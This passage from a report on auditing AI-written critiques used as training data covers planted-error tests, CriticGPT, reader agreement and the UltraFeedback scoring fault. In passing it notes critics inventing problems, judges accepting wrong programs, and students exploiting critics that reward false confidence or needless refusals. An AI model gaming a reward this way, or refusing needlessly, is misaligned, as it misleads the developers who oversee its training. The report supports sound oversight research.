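The critiques can be grouped by verdict, by topic, or by the quality of the answer, since Lan and colleagues found that high-quality answers are harder to criticise well. According to the scientists' comments in the work of Kim and colleagues, most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from three weaknesses: poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long documents, and making too much of minor issues. Critiques on specialist topics, critiques of long answers, and complaints about small faults are therefore also good groups to check.

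Sorting critiques by type of error works only for those that name an error. A false approval doesn't name the error it missed, so a reader has to find it unaided. Planted errors avoid this problem because their locations are already known.

### Planting errors to count the misses

The experiment proposed earlier would test students by planting known errors in correct answers, and the same method can test a teacher. The teacher criticises the altered and unaltered answers using the same instructions that produced the corpus. Someone then counts how many planted errors of each kind it misses and how many errors it falsely reports in the unaltered answers.

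With 30 misses out of 100 planted errors of one kind, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 22% to 40%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a blind spot from occasional misses.

The miss rate also helps estimate how many wrong answers in the corpus the teacher approved. Suppose it rejected 22,000 of 50,000 answers, and a sample suggests that 90% of those rejections, or 19,800, are justified. If it catches 70% of planted errors, the corpus should contain about 19,800/0.7, or 28,300, wrong answers, of which the teacher would have approved about 8,500. This assumes planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones, but Tang and colleagues found that errors planted by a model can be much too simple.

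Scoring reviews of claims with known flaws is fairly easy because the scorer knows what to look for. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a test in which five models reviewed such claims. A model judge decided whether each review had identified the flaw, and a researcher independently labelled 100 of the reviews. The judge and the researcher agreed on 95, and the judge was stricter on the other five. By the researcher's count, 44 reviews found the flaw and 56 raised some other concern. Because every review raised a concern, an objection from these models is little evidence that they have found the real problem.

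The best-known use of planted errors is in CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI introduced in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* in 2024. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic and were supposed to use only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

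OpenAI had several reasons for using answers with planted bugs. People comparing critiques of ordinary answers may be swayed by style, can't always verify an obscure claim, and may not notice what a critique leaves out. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious error. The contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of the bug.

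CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On natural bugs that people had already found, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT invented problems and made trivial complaints far more often than people did. In one example, it reviewed a program meant to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". It correctly warned that the program's path check would also accept a directory with a similar name, but then suggested that opening the file in read-only mode could be a security risk.

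People who could see CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones. Human editing may therefore be better at removing false claims from a collection of critiques than at pointing out errors the teacher model missed.

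OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases judged the answer substantially worse than its rating. Second raters who saw no critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some raters may have accepted a false critique. In a test with difficult competition programs, critiques didn't significantly help people choose between a right and a wrong solution, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

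These results are old and current critics are much stronger, but training on planted errors can still give a critic blind spots. CriticGPT trained mostly on planted bugs, which were more severe than natural ones and harder to spot, and it learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. Planted errors also can't reveal a critic's blind spots for errors that nobody thought to plant.

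### Can people tell a good critique from a bad one?

The sampling calculations assume that readers recognise a bad critique. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But most criticisms were correct, so two people who usually say "correct" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, which gives 0.82, because kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common than the other.

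The low figure is still informative for an audit, because an audit has to count bad critiques, which are rare. If both scientists in a pair rejected about the same share of criticisms, the published figures imply that each rejected about 11%, and that the second confirmed only a little over a third of the first one's rejections. A single reader may therefore estimate the overall error rate fairly well but be unreliable at choosing which critiques to delete.

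Choosing readers who know the subject should help. *ReviewScore* (2025) reports moderate agreement (0.489 on a scale similar to kappa's) among experts who checked points in peer reviews for misinformation. Most of the disagreements came from experts whose research was far from the reviewed paper's topic.

A model can do some of the checking. In *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts rated 226 review points about seven papers. Their agreement with one another was 0.597, and a model's agreement with them was 0.624. The model could plausibly replace one of the experts, but this comparison can't show whether it is more accurate than they are, and seven papers is a small sample.

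If a test with known answers reveals how often a checker errs, a simple correction removes the average effect of its mistakes. Let d be the share of bad critiques that the checker catches and f the share of good ones that it wrongly condemns. Then

true share = (observed share − f) / (d − f).

If readers call 20% of critiques bad, catch 70% of the bad ones and wrongly condemn 5% of the good ones, the true share of bad critiques is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 23%. If they catch only half of the bad ones, it is 33%. Kim and colleagues applied this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two criticisms made the same point. GPT-5.4 judged 65,704 pairs, and they measured its error rates on 164 pairs labelled by hand. The same approach could extend a small human audit to a whole corpus, though it corrects only the count and doesn't identify which critiques are bad.

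It is less clear how easily a persuasive false critique misleads a reader. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, come closest to testing this. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English that were too hard for most of them. Some answered alone, some after reading two answers by a model, and some after also reading two critiques of those answers by the same model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

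| Questions and model | People alone | With the model's answers | With its answers and critiques | The model's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 47.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 61.7 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 61.7 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 65.6 |

In three of the four cases, people who read the critiques were more accurate than the critiques, so these readers didn't simply follow them. But the critiques added little beyond the answers themselves, and in one case people did slightly worse with them. With about 64 questions per test, most of these differences amount to one or two questions.

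Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On mathematics with the smaller model, adding the critiques raised their average confidence from 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5, but their accuracy by only three points. Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people notice a model's most consistent errors, which are the ones a student model is most likely to copy.

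A critique may also steer readers through the issues it raises. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI-written critique gave a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them see the paper clearly or drawn them all towards the view it expressed. Either way, readers who have seen the same critique don't give independent opinions of the answer.

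It is therefore safer for auditors to solve the problem, or at least judge the answer, before they open the critique. Elasky and colleagues found that in 35% to 70% of cases where a model judge accepted a wrong program, it had run only the test cases that the debating models supplied. A human reader who follows the critique's own calculation could easily make a similar mistake.

### UltraFeedback: a fault that sorting exposed

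Some faults are easy to find if someone looks in the right place. UltraFeedback is a widely used public collection of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 rated every answer on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and wrote a critique with an overall score. Developers used the scores to decide which answer a student model should learn to prefer.

Argilla, a company that makes tools for reviewing data, sorted the preferred answers by score and read those at the top. Some had the highest possible score, 10, but a critique that described them as very bad. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, later narrowed the search to about 2,000 problematic examples, and reported the fault to the dataset's developers.

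Argilla's account doesn't explain the cause. A perfect score beside a scathing critique looks more like a data-processing error, such as reading a 1 as a 10, than a misjudgement by GPT-4, but that is only a guess.

Reading a random sample could easily have missed the fault. If the 2,000 examples are single answers, they make up 0.8% of about 256,000 answers, and a sample of 50 would contain none of them about two-thirds of the time. Sorting worked because the fault had moved bad answers to the top of the list.

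While work on the original scores continued, Argilla switched to the average of GPT-4's four separate ratings. This changed the preferred answer for about half of the prompts, far more than 2,000 faulty examples can explain. Many of the original preferences were probably close calls. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that GPT-4 often gave both answers in a pair the same score, and cites only 59% to 68% agreement with human judgements.

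Argilla trained a model called Notus on the new preferences, using the same recipe as Zephyr, an earlier model that had used the faulty scores. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34 for Zephyr, and 91.4% on another chat benchmark, against 90.6%. These results alone give little sign that Zephyr's training data contained a serious fault. According to an edit to the Notus model card by the Hugging Face user dvilasuero, Zephyr's developers also ran an experiment to validate the switch to average ratings.

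In general, checkers should look for critiques that contradict their own verdict or score. *RealCritic* (2025) includes a checklist of such contradictions that graduate students in science and engineering used to judge critiques. For example, a critique may call a solution correct while reporting an error in one of its steps, or call it wrong after confirming every step. A program can narrow the search by flagging critiques that pair harsh words with high scores.

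*Helpful or Safe?* argues that reducing UltraFeedback's ratings to one preferred answer requires choosing between helpfulness and safety when they conflict. Average ratings can hide this problem, and fixing the faulty scores doesn't settle which value should take priority.

### An audit for each use

How much checking a corpus needs depends on how a false critique can reach the student.

*Critiques shown only during training* do the most harm through false repairs if the student learns to write the revised answer, and through false locations and reasons if the teacher computes probabilities for the student's answer with the critique in view. The developer should check the revised answers before reading many critiques, and 50 to 100 critiques are probably enough to find gross faults. The developer should also document how many revised answers passed a check, whether the teacher had a reference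 answer, and whether the real critiques worked better than a fixed sentence used in their place.

*Critiques the student learns to write* need the most reading, because the student is trained to reproduce every sentence. Missed errors and wrong reasons matter most, especially if they are concentrated in one kind of question. With eight groups and 60 critiques from each, one reader would need about 58 hours at the scientists' pace, and two independent readers would need twice that in total. The documentation should give the error rate and interval for each group, the miss rate for each kind of planted error, and the share of approvals. It should also describe the readers' expertise and how often they agreed that a critique was bad.

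Critiques used as a reward can do serious harm even if their average error rate is low, because the student learns to produce whatever the critic overrates. Consistent overrating matters most, including high scores for false confidence or needless refusals. One audit before training isn't enough, because the student's answers change during training. The developer should document how it converts critiques into scores, which model graded the final results, and the results of each audit during training.

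The table lists the main checks and what supports each of them.

| Use | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All | Read the highest- and lowest-scoring items and look for contradictions | Evidence: reading the top scores exposed the UltraFeedback fault |
| All | Choose readers who know the subject | Evidence: disagreements in *ReviewScore* |
| All | Judge the answer before reading the critique | Mostly reasoning |
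| Shown only during training | Check the revised answers against a key | Reasoning: the student trains on these answers |
| Shown only during training | Compare the critiques with a fixed sentence | Evidence: earlier training experiments used this comparison |
| Written by the student | Read about 60 critiques from each group | Calculation, assuming reliable readers |
| Written by the student | Test the teacher on about 100 planted errors of each kind | Evidence for the method from CriticGPT; the number is a calculation |
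| Written by the student | Test the student on the same errors before and after training | Reasoning |
| Turned into a reward | Have people read the current student's top-scoring answers at intervals | Reasoning, supported by the UltraFeedback case |
| Turned into a reward | Plant errors in good answers and check that the reward falls | Reasoning |
| Turned into a reward | Use an unrelated model or people to grade the results | Evidence: judges favoured their own students |

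If an audit finds a bad group of critiques, the developer can remove them or have a better teacher rewrite them. The next check should use a fresh sample from that group, because a developer who fixed only the critiques in the old sample would make that sample look clean and leave the rest unchanged.
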